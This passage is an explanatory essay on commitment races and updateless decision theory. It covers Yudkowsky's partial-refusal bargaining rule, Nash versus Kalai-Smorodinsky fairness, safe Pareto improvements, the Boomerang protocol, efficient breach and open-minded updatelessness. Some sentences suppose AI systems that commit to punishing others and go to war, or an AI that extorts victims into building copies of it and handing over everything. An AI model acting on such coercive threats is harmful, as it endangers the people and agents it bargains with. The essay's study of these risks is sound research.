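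This changes if a driver can learn the result early and still throw out the steering wheel. Suppose Column secretly runs the program and finds that it names Row. Column can then visibly commit to going straight and collect 9 instead of 3. Nesov's requirement prevents this by having both drivers bind themselves to the program before it runs. Column then can't tailor a commitment to the result, because Column is already bound by the time the result is known.

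Martín Soto objects that the race to commit first can start earlier, over which contract to accept. If a program names Row with probability p, Row expects 3 + 6p and Column expects 9 − 6p. Row might commit to accepting only a program with p = 0.9, and to going straight if Column refuses it. Column then gets 3.6 on average by accepting and at most 3 by refusing, so Column accepts and Row expects 8.4. Nobody knows the program's output yet, but both drivers know its odds, and each wants to pick them.

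Richard Ngo suggested that races arise because updateless agents commit separately, and that they would disappear if agents made only symmetric commitments, such as his agreement that each will follow Z if the other does. Soto replied that this assumes the problem away, because agents can also race to decide whether to restrict themselves to symmetric commitments. An agent that first commits to rejecting them puts the other in the position of a driver in a game of chicken who has just seen the opponent throw out the steering wheel. Nesov's argument shows why two agents who already share a contract don't need to race. As he conceded, it doesn't explain how they would come to share one, which is the central question.

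### Refusing part of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that act foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. His example is a version of the ultimatum game, in which two players can divide $10 but get nothing if they fail to agree. Yudkowsky considers $5 each fair, but the other player demands $6 and threatens to refuse anything less. A consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense would take the remaining $4. Yudkowsky would accept with probability slightly less than 5/6, so the other player would get slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average. The other player would do better by asking for $5, and committing to the $6 demand earlier wouldn't help.

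The same rule works for any demand above $5. If the demand is d dollars, the responder agrees with probability just under 5/d.

| Demand | Probability of agreeing | Demander expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | Just under 83% | Just under $5 | About $3.33 |
| $8 | Just under 63% | Just under $5 | About $1.25 |
| $9 | Just under 56% | Just under $5 | About $0.56 |

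When someone demands $6, the rule earns the responder $3.33 on average, while always agreeing would earn $4. The responder accepts this loss as part of a policy that gives others no reason to make such demands, much as an updateless traveller pays the driver after reaching town. The rule is also less wasteful than refusing every unfair offer, because two people who honestly disagree about whether $5 or $6 is fair still reach a deal about five times in six.

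One of Soto's readers proposed a similar policy for Chicken. A driver who learns that the other has committed to going straight should still go straight often enough to make the other regret committing. With the payoffs above, a committed driver gets 9 if the other swerves, so going straight slightly more than 2/9 of the time lowers the committed driver's average to below 7, the payoff when both swerve. The driver using this policy gets about 2.3 on average, instead of the 3 from always swerving, and some of these encounters end in a crash.

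### Whose idea of fairness

Yudkowsky's rule compares demands with a fair division, but bargainers may not agree on what is fair. In an example from Kokotajlo, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When the two systems meet years later, they go to war.

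The two standards can differ considerably. In a constructed example, A may run a machine for up to ten hours. Each hour gives A 1 and reduces B's payoff by 0.3, from 10 if the machine never runs. If they fight, both get nothing. Under the Nash solution, A runs the machine for all ten hours and gets 10, while B gets 7, so the product of their payoffs is 70. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the machine runs for about 7.7 hours and each side gets about 7.7, or 77% of its maximum. If A has committed to accept no less than 10 and B no less than 7.7, they fight and B gets nothing, although B would have got 7 on A's terms.

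Partial refusal would help here. If B agreed to A's terms just under 77% of the time, A would expect to get slightly less than 7.7, and the two would usually avoid a fight. But A might see B's policy as bullying and respond to it.

Soto thinks this problem is fundamental. The rule makes sense if you expect the other player to adjust to it. But they may expect you to adjust, and may punish people whose idea of fairness is too far from their own. Suppose the demander asks for $6 from anyone who always agrees and $9 from anyone who sometimes refuses. A responder who follows Yudkowsky's rule expects about $0.56, but could get $4 by always agreeing. The demander loses almost nothing by asking for $9, because under the rule every excessive demand is worth just under $5 to them on average. The responder could make larger demands clearly worse for the demander by refusing them more often, but then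 even more deals would fail.

Yudkowsky expects highly intelligent agents to bargain in a way that gives none of them a reason to try to be one level more sophisticated than the others. Soto agreed that they could bargain this way, but asked why most of them would. He thinks the principle that nobody should gain by being more sophisticated is itself a higher-level idea of fairness, which agents might not share. An AI that starts out believing that most others simulate it and adjust to what they find will want to be stubborn.

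Anthony DiGiovanni, who researches conflict between AI systems, argued that even in a prisoner's dilemma, one player might use a program that cooperates only on terms as lopsided as those in the variant of the payment contract that leaves B with 0.5. Equal cooperation is an obvious choice when the two players' positions are identical, but when they differ, several divisions can look equally fair. He also doubted that all highly intelligent agents would arrive at the same decision procedure, because well-informed people still disagree about what it means to do well in problems like Newcomb's.

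DiGiovanni argued that a sensible agent can end up carrying out a threat that hurts it, because it may have made a commitment that looked profitable beforehand and then had the bad luck to meet someone who wouldn't give in. The same reasoning supports Ana signing after she loses the arbitration. An argument for keeping commitments that turn out badly applies to threats and excessive demands as much as to promises. When two bargainers have made incompatible threats or demands, following that argument makes the conflict harder to escape.

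Wei Dai had been thinking about these races on and off since 2009 and had made little progress. He didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He thought it plausible that there was no tidy solution, and that agents would try to win the races by being as clever as they could, or would mix racing with trade. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need.

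Agents may not get better at avoiding these collisions as they become more intelligent. In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto points out that as an AI improves at the board game Go, it can beat a human more easily but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. He thinks coordination is more like playing against a copy, since smarter agents find better ways both to cooperate and to get a slightly larger share. Which of these improves faster is an open question, and the comparison may be too pessimistic, because two bargainers can both avoid a fight, while only one Go player can win.

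Kokotajlo is more hopeful than Soto. He expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle the problem reasonably well, but worries that people will build agents that don't. He suggests that an agent could think about bargaining in general, but not about what particular opponents may have committed to, until it has adopted a good strategy. Like Demski's short first computation, this works only if the agent can tell early which thoughts to postpone.

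He also points out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Dai was less reassured by human experience. He thought people were bad at resisting threats, and that an AI that learned from them might be no better. A human exploiter has to keep victims alive and fairly content so that they go on working, whereas an AI might demand that its victims build a copy of it and hand over everything.

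### Replacing the war and keeping the winner

Bargainers who can't agree on what is fair may still agree that some peaceful outcome would be better for both of them than war. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer built on this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Their kind is "safe" because it doesn't depend on any estimate of how the bargaining would have gone.

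In their demand game, two countries want to annex a desert where geologists have found oil. Each can raise an army or not, and can claim the desert or yield it. If both send armies to claim it, they fight a devastating war. If both claim it without armies, there is no war. A country with an army can invade one without. Suppose the payoffs are:

| | Army, claim | Army, yield | No army, claim | No army, yield |
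|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, claim** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, claim** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army and yielding is better for a country than either unarmed option, whatever the other country does. Both countries will therefore raise armies, which leaves the four outcomes in the upper left. These four form a game of Chicken, in which war corresponds to the crash.

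Each parliament appoints a delegate to make the decision, because it trusts the delegate's judgment more than its own. It doesn't know whether the delegate will claim or yield. The simplest instruction is to do whatever seems best for the country, but this could lead to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose an instruction that works roughly like this:

*If the other country has given its delegate this same instruction, do not raise an army. Choose between claiming and yielding as if you had one, and treat a double claim as being as bad as war. Otherwise, play the original game as well as you can.*

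If both parliaments give this instruction, the delegates face the same four payoffs as before, attached to unarmed options, so they should make the same choices. If one would have claimed and the other yielded, the payoffs are still 2 and 0. If both would have yielded, each country still gets 1. If both would have claimed, they now do so without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −5. If the probability of war under the original instruction is w, each country gains 6w on average. Neither parliament has to know w to see that it can't end up worse off.

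The delegates are instructed to treat a double claim as a war, even though both parliaments know that it would be worth 1 to each country. If the delegates used the true payoffs for the unarmed game, claiming would be better for each of them whatever the other did, so both would claim and each country would get 1. A country whose delegate would otherwise have won the desert would then be 1 worse off by signing, and might refuse. Keeping the threat of war in the delegates' calculations preserves whatever advantage either side would have had without the contract.

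The argument assumes that the delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that having such options available doesn't affect their choice among the rest. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of their options. The countries must be able to see each other's instructions, and the delegates must follow them. Real delegates might violate the assumption about names. For example, a delegate might take an imaginary war less seriously than a real one and so claim more boldly.

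The parliaments commit before they know the result, but learning it early would do less harm here than with the payment contract. If a parliament secretly learned how the delegates would play, signing would either prevent a war or change nothing, so the parliament would never have a reason to refuse.

The agreement must still be binding after the delegates have chosen without armies, because either country could then gain by raising an army, which would be worth 5. The condition about identical instructions protects a country that gives the new instruction alone, just as Tennenholtz's matching programs do.

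Oesterheld and Conitzer don't assume that the players can assign probabilities to what their delegates will do. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé ask whether players who do have such probabilities would want these agreements. Their players submit programs that can read each other and, if their original choices would lead to a wasteful outcome, renegotiate to reach one that is better for both players. The paper shows that, under fairly mild conditions on what the players believe, each would rather submit a program that renegotiates than one that doesn't.

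The players might still disagree about which improvement to accept. A double claim could give each country 1, or it could give the whole desert to one of them, and both results are better than war. This is the same kind of dispute as before, with less at stake. DiGiovanni and his co-authors show that, under similar conditions, each player should be willing to renegotiate at least as far as the efficient outcome that is worst for them. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. In Chicken, the efficient outcomes give a driver 9, 7 or 3. Two programs that renegotiated in this way would therefore guarantee each owner at least 3, instead of the 0 from a crash, without agreeing beforehand on a particular improvement.

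A player might worry that if a crash becomes less harmful, the other side will demand more. If that happened, being willing to renegotiate could leave the player worse off, so the conditions on beliefs have to limit this effect. In the demand game, delegates address the same concern by treating a double claim as a war.

None of this determines who gets the desert, and each country still has a reason to be the first to commit to claiming it. DiGiovanni thinks people should mostly leave the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable AI systems and concentrate on putting protections like these in place before those systems make irreversible commitments.

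### Commitments that can still come back

Another proposal, called Boomerang, tries to make the race itself less dangerous by delaying when commitments become binding. The name refers to a thrown steering wheel that flies back, giving the driver one chance to catch it. The drivers publish their commitments through a shared system, such as the Ethereum blockchain or an international body, which timestamps each one. A driver can cancel a commitment until a fixed delay has passed, after which it becomes binding.

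Suppose the delay is a minute, and Alice commits to going straight one second before Bob does. Before the minute is up, each submits a scrambled final decision that nobody can read yet and its author can't change later. A final decision may depend on another driver's only if that driver's commitment becomes binding earlier. Bob can therefore submit "cancel my commitment if Alice keeps hers", while Alice has to decide without knowing his decision. If she keeps her commitment, Bob swerves and gets 3 instead of dying in a crash. He could still keep his own commitment and hope that she cancels hers, but the conditional decision is safer, and both drivers know that only he can make it.

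Alice would gain by showing Bob her final decision early, since he would then have to give way. To prevent this, the protocol lets anyone who knows a decision before the deadline cancel the commitment. If Alice shows Bob that she will keep her commitment, he can cancel it.

Both drivers can do better if a further rule lets them pay each other. Bob might offer Alice 2.5 to swerve when he does. She would get 9.5 instead of 9, and he would get 4.5 instead of 3. If Bob permits it, Alice can make her decision depend on this later offer, so she can keep her advantage until he is bound to pay.

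The protocol still rewards whoever publishes first, but it aims to have only one race, at the very beginning, and to give everyone time afterwards to notice conflicts between their commitments. Its main weakness is that agents may be able to bind themselves outside it. Alice could also announce her decision and pay a reliable third party to submit it for her. Bob would believe the announcement but couldn't prove that he knew the decision, so he couldn't cancel it. The protocol also goes back to using clock time to decide who is first, which requires a system that both parties can reach. Agents who can only predict each other have no shared record of who committed first, and each may believe that the other should swerve.

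## A delivery contract that can be left for a fee

The Boomerang drivers are safer because they can cancel a commitment before it becomes binding. Some contracts let a party leave even after it has learned the result. This would ruin the payment contract, but it can make other contracts better for both sides.

In a constructed example, a seller promises to deliver goods worth 14 to the buyer for a price of 10. Delivery will cost the seller 4 with probability 0.8 and 30 with probability 0.2, and neither party knows which when they sign. If the cost is 4, the seller gains 6 and the buyer gains 4. If it is 30, the seller spends 30 to supply goods worth 14 and loses 20, and the buyer still gains 4.

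A seller who must deliver whatever the cost therefore expects 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 20 = 0.8. If the contract lets the seller leave by paying the buyer 5, the seller will deliver when delivery costs 4 and leave when it would cost 30, since losing 5 is better than losing 20. If leaving is free, the seller makes the same choices but pays nothing to leave.

| Exit | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Total |
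|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 |
| For a fee of 5 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 8 |
| Free | 4.8 | 3.2 | 8 |

Both sides prefer a contract with an exit fee to one with no exit. If exit is free, the seller sees the cost and then decides case by case whether to honour the contract. Compared with no exit, free exit leaves the buyer worse off but raises the combined gain by 3.2. In the payment contract, deciding case by case reduced the combined gain from 6 to zero.

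The payment contract is always worth performing, because it costs one agent 4 and brings the other 10. If the agent named to pay could leave by giving the other agent 3 instead, it would do so, and each would expect ½ × 3 − ½ × 3 = 0. The delivery contract is not always worth performing. Delivering at a cost of 30 destroys 16 in total value, so the seller and the buyer can both gain from an arrangement that prevents it.

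### Efficient breach

Any fee between 4 and 20 makes both sides better off than having no exit. The lower limit is what the buyer would have gained from delivery. Lawyers call a payment of this size expectation damages, and courts often award it when somebody breaks a contract. In the simplest version of the theory of efficient breach, such damages give people a reason to perform a contract when doing so increases the total gain, and to break it otherwise. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had already described the duty to keep a contract as only a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't.

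Suppose the cost could also turn out to be 12. The goods would still be worth more to the buyer than they cost, but a seller who could leave for free would do so to avoid losing 2, and the buyer would miss out on a gain of 4. A seller who owes 4 for leaving will deliver unless the cost is above 14, which is what the goods are worth to the buyer.

Critics of the theory object that someone who promises to deliver has not promised to deliver *or pay*. Legal economists also find the basic version too simple, because these damages don't deter every kind of opportunism and other remedies can work as well or better. For instance, the parties could sign the contract with no exit and renegotiate if the cost is 30. If the seller offered 12 to cancel, the buyer would accept, because delivery is worth only 4 to the buyer. The seller would then expect 2.4 and the buyer 5.6, for the same total of 8. But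 unlike a fee agreed beforehand, renegotiation requires that the parties be able to talk once the cost is known, and it lets the buyer hold out for nearly 20.

### Waiting for the other side to leave

Leaving gets more complicated when both parties can do it. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, studied this for software agents that negotiate on behalf of their owners. In their model, a buyer who wants a task done and a seller who can do it agree on a price and on a penalty for each side. The buyer then learns its best alternative, the lowest price anyone else would charge, and the seller learns its own, the highest price anyone else would pay. Neither sees the other's alternative, but both know how likely each possible price is. Either can leave by paying its penalty to the other.

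In one of their examples, the buyer's alternative is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the seller's anywhere from 0 to 110. The buyer won't pay more than the average of 50 under a fully binding contract, and the seller won't take less than the average of 55, so no such contract is possible. But both do better with a contract that has a price of 52.5 and a penalty for leaving of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller. The buyer then pays about 45.8 on average and the seller receives about 61.7. Both gain because each can take an unusually good alternative and otherwise has the contract to fall back on.

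A seller who ignored the buyer's options would leave this contract for any offer above 72.5, the price plus the penalty. But if the seller stays and the buyer leaves, the seller is free without paying and collects 30 as well. Suppose the seller has to declare first, and the buyer will leave with probability p if the seller stays. With an alternative worth x, the seller gets x − 20 by leaving and p(x + 30) + (1 − p) × 52.5 on average by staying. Leaving is better only if

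x > 52.5 + (20 + 30p)/(1 − p).

The buyer leaves if its alternative costs less than 22.5, so p is 0.225, and the seller waits for an offer above 87.

If the buyer and seller must declare at the same time whether they are leaving, each holds back in the hope that the other will leave. With penalties of 26.25 for the buyer and 30 for the seller, the buyer leaves only for an alternative below 20.5, and the seller only for one above 90.2. Suppose the buyer finds somebody who will do the task for 24, and the seller finds a customer who will pay 85. Each would do better by paying the penalty and leaving than by carrying on, but neither leaves, and together they miss a gain of 61.

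Despite this waste, Sandholm and Lesser prove that exits are usually worth having. If the outside offers have limits, the parties can set penalties so high that nobody ever leaves, which makes the contract binding. A contract with the best penalties is therefore never worse than a binding one. It is strictly better if the buyer's outside offer might turn out lower than the seller's average outside offer, or if the seller's might turn out higher than the buyer's average.

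The proof for the first case starts from any binding contract. We raise the price slightly, make the seller's penalty too high to be worth paying, and set the buyer's penalty equal to the new price minus the seller's average alternative. The seller then expects to receive the new price whether the buyer stays or leaves. The buyer leaves only for an offer below the seller's average alternative, and saves enough on those occasions to cover a small rise in price. As with expectation damages, the party that leaves compensates the other and keeps the rest of the gain.

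This doesn't work if the party left behind has too little to go back to. Suppose the seller has to turn down a definite offer in order to sign, and the buyer learns of its alternative only afterwards. If the seller's fallback is by then worth less than the average price for which the buyer would leave, no penalties can make one side better off than under a binding contract without making the other worse off. Sandholm and Lesser think this exception is fairly narrow. The seller in this case has relied on a promise, and such reliance was also the consideration that survived Moore's doubts about past decisions.

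### Clauses that nobody could write

The seller decides whether to deliver after learning the cost, but the parties agreed on the right to leave and its price before they knew the cost. The exit fee makes the buyer better off only because the seller is committed to paying it. A seller who also decided afterwards whether to pay the fee would refuse, and the buyer would be back to 3.2. If the buyer had foreseen this, it might have insisted on a contract with no exit.

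The contract with an exit fee is easier to keep, however, because the seller has to be willing to lose only 5 instead of 20. If the worst penalty for defaulting is a loss of 10, the seller will pay the exit fee but would break a contract with no exit.

The parties could also get the same result with a contract that has no exit. It could require the seller to deliver if the cost is 4, and to pay the buyer 5 and deliver nothing if the cost is 30. The seller would follow this contract whatever it required, as Nesov recommends, and the expected payoffs would still be 3.8 and 4.2. An adjudicator that knew the seller's cost could give the same instructions. On Nesov's view, the parties should judge a contract by its general properties before they accept it. "Deliver at any cost" was, on this view, a poor contract.

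Economists call contracts with clauses of this kind contingency contracts. Sandholm and Lesser acknowledge that these are better than exit penalties if the parties can foresee every relevant event and check whether it has happened. Exit penalties generally leave some waste, because each party waits for the other to leave. But the parties often can't foresee every event, or can't program what they know into the agent that negotiates for them. Events can also matter in combination, so the contract may need an unmanageable number of clauses. And if only one party can observe an event, that party may lie about it. A seller whose true cost was 12 would report a cost of 30 if that released it from the contract without a fee.

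An exit fee deals with all three difficulties by letting the seller, who knows the facts, decide whether to leave and pay the fee. The buyer doesn't have to verify the seller's cost or understand why the seller left. The option to leave therefore replaces calculations that the parties couldn't write into the contract.

The example refutes the claim that parties should always commit to a particular act before they know the facts. Nesov's claim is consistent with the example because it is about committing to a rule, and the rule can include an exit. But allowing an exit makes his claim less demanding than it first appears. When a contract is too simple to determine what its parties should do, they may do better to keep some of the decision for themselves, and they have to decide how much when they sign.

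The parties can also set the penalties wrongly, because they choose them based on their beliefs at the time. In another of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a seller turns down a certain payment of 55 to sign a contract with a price of 60 and a penalty of 10 if the buyer leaves. The seller believes the buyer's alternative will cost between 50 and 150, so that the buyer would never leave. It will actually cost between 0 and 100. The buyer leaves half the time, and the seller, who has nothing to fall back on, receives 35 on average. That is 20 less than the payment it turned down. The buyer pays 47.5 on average, which is 2.5 less than it would pay without the contract.

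### Possibilities absent from the prior

This seller had considered the buyer's alternatives but misjudged them. A party may also fail to think of a possibility at all. An updateless agent's prior gives no probability to a possibility the agent has never conceived of, so the policy that is best by that prior may be a terrible response if that possibility occurs.

Suppose the seller of the goods worth 14 has signed the contract with no exit, and then learns that a government may ban exports, which would raise the cost of delivery to 100. Neither side had considered this. The seller now thinks it should have given a ban a probability of 0.05 from the start, and reduces the other two probabilities in proportion, to 0.76 and 0.19. Under the revised prior, a promise to deliver whatever happens was worth −3.74, while a promise with an exception for the ban would have been worth 0.76.

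In the terminology of *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), a closed-minded seller ignores the discovery and sticks to its plan, so it delivers at a loss of 90 if the ban comes. An open-minded seller works out what its prior should have been if it had been aware of the new possibility from the start. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those that fit what it has already done. If the buyer would have signed either way, the open-minded seller acts as though the exception had been in the contract. Closed-mindedness may not be well defined, since an agent could discover that the action its plan requires is impossible.

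Becoming open-minded in this way is different from updating on evidence. Macé and colleagues show the difference with a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who predicts her perfectly and moves first. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to go straight whatever she sees, the predictor will swerve. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor goes straight, the predictor will go straight.

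Alice commits to going straight, then sees the other driver go straight too, which she had thought impossible. It occurs to her that some drivers might be "crazy" and go straight whatever her policy is. Let c be the probability she now thinks she should have assigned to meeting such a driver. A policy of always going straight was worth −10c, and one of swerving when the other driver goes straight was worth −1. Open-minded Alice therefore swerves if c is above 10%.

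If c is only 5%, she goes straight and crashes. By then she can be certain that the other driver is crazy, because a normal one would have swerved. But she chooses her policy using her revised prior, not what she has just seen, so she accepts the crash for the same reason that an FDT agent takes the box with the bomb. Open-mindedness corrects a prior that left something out, but it doesn't help an agent that had good reason to think its bad luck was unlikely.

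### Discoveries that somebody else arranges

Open-minded agents can also be exploited. Suppose Alice would settle on a c of 50% once she thought of crazy drivers. A normal predictor can foresee this, so it goes straight to make her think of them, and she swerves. She gets −1 against this driver, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues consider a version of open-mindedness in which an agent never revises a policy if doing so would make the agent exploitable. Under this version, Alice always goes straight, which by her revised prior is worth −5 instead of −1. They prove that no rule can always be both unexploitable and best by the revised prior, and they prefer the rule that is best. Under that rule, Alice loses 1 to the manipulative driver, but she thinks half of the drivers she might have met would have killed her.

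An open-minded seller who loses money on delivery has a motive to claim that it had overlooked something, and the buyer can't easily tell a real discovery from an excuse. Raz's exception for new evidence in arbitration had the same problem. An exit fee reduces it. With a fee of 5, the contract would still be worth 3.36 to the seller under the revised prior, so the seller has no reason to regret signing it. If the ban comes, the seller pays 5 and doesn't have to prove that the ban was unforeseeable.

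Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should choose its revised prior. The seller kept the ratio between the two old probabilities the same. This is a popular rule, but its critics point out that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. For example, a government considering a ban may also tax exports, which would make a cost of 30 more likely than it seemed.

### When a prior is good enough to act on forever

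Abram Demski thinks that updateless agents need some way to revise their priors even when they haven't overlooked anything. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week. An updateless agent pays forever, because the calculation is the same every week. Demski expects that many readers who would pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

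He also points out that puzzles of this kind assume a suitable prior. An agent that has to learn about an unfamiliar world needs to start with a very broad prior, which will include some strange possibilities. Suppose it gives a probability of one half to being born in a world ruled by lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update on what they see. The agent is in fact born on Earth and can see that there are no lizards. If the reward is large enough, it will still refuse to pay Omega, because it chooses its policy using its original probabilities, even though it now knows the lizards don't exist.

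Demski considers a rule under which the agent eventually updates on every fact, but slowly enough to pay Omega in the meantime. He doesn't claim that rationality requires this. An imaginary critic in his essay objects that an agent that updates is inconsistent over time and has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. In the critic's view, an updateless agent passes up a gain only when its prior gives it a good reason to. Demski replies that the reason is good only if the prior is good. If we had to build an AI that used our own prior, and had narrowed that prior down to two candidates, we would want the AI to find out which was right instead of acting forever on our initial uncertainty. We are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior we ought to have.

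Martín Soto concludes more generally in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that no agent ever knows enough to fix its prior permanently, because there is always more to learn and no reliable way to tell beforehand what will matter. Someone who has thought about commitment races for three seconds is clearly not ready to bind themselves forever. People today know far more, but that may still be very little compared with what they would need to know about bargaining between superintelligent AI systems.

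Soto compares a permanent commitment to betting everything on one's prior. Agents that keep updating may last longer, as cautious gamblers do, though he admits others may exploit them until they have little left. He thinks open-mindedness only helps an agent judge which partial commitments look safe, without removing this conflict, and the agent has to make that judgment with its present beliefs.

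The seller with an exit fee fits Yudkowsky's reply that an updateless agent can still learn. The seller finds out the cost and leaves if it is 30, as it planned when it signed. Yudkowsky adds that knowing something should leave such an agent worse off only if somebody accepts a loss to punish it for knowing.

Yudkowsky's reply works less well for the export ban. Soto worried that the earlier self might plan badly for later discoveries, but here it had no plan, because it had never thought of a ban. An open-minded agent makes up for the missing plan by asking what its earlier self should have wanted, and the answer depends on a prior it has only just chosen.

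A commenter defended open-mindedness against Soto's doubts, arguing that if an agent knows of a reason why staying open-minded would hurt it, such as an opponent who will take advantage, the open-minded approach can recommend a fixed commitment. If the agent knows of no such reason, it would be arbitrary to assume that one exists. Macé and colleagues suggest one such reason, which is that other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate and so be more willing to rely on it. A buyer can work out in advance what a seller will do at a cost of 4 or 30, but not how the seller will respond to something neither has imagined.
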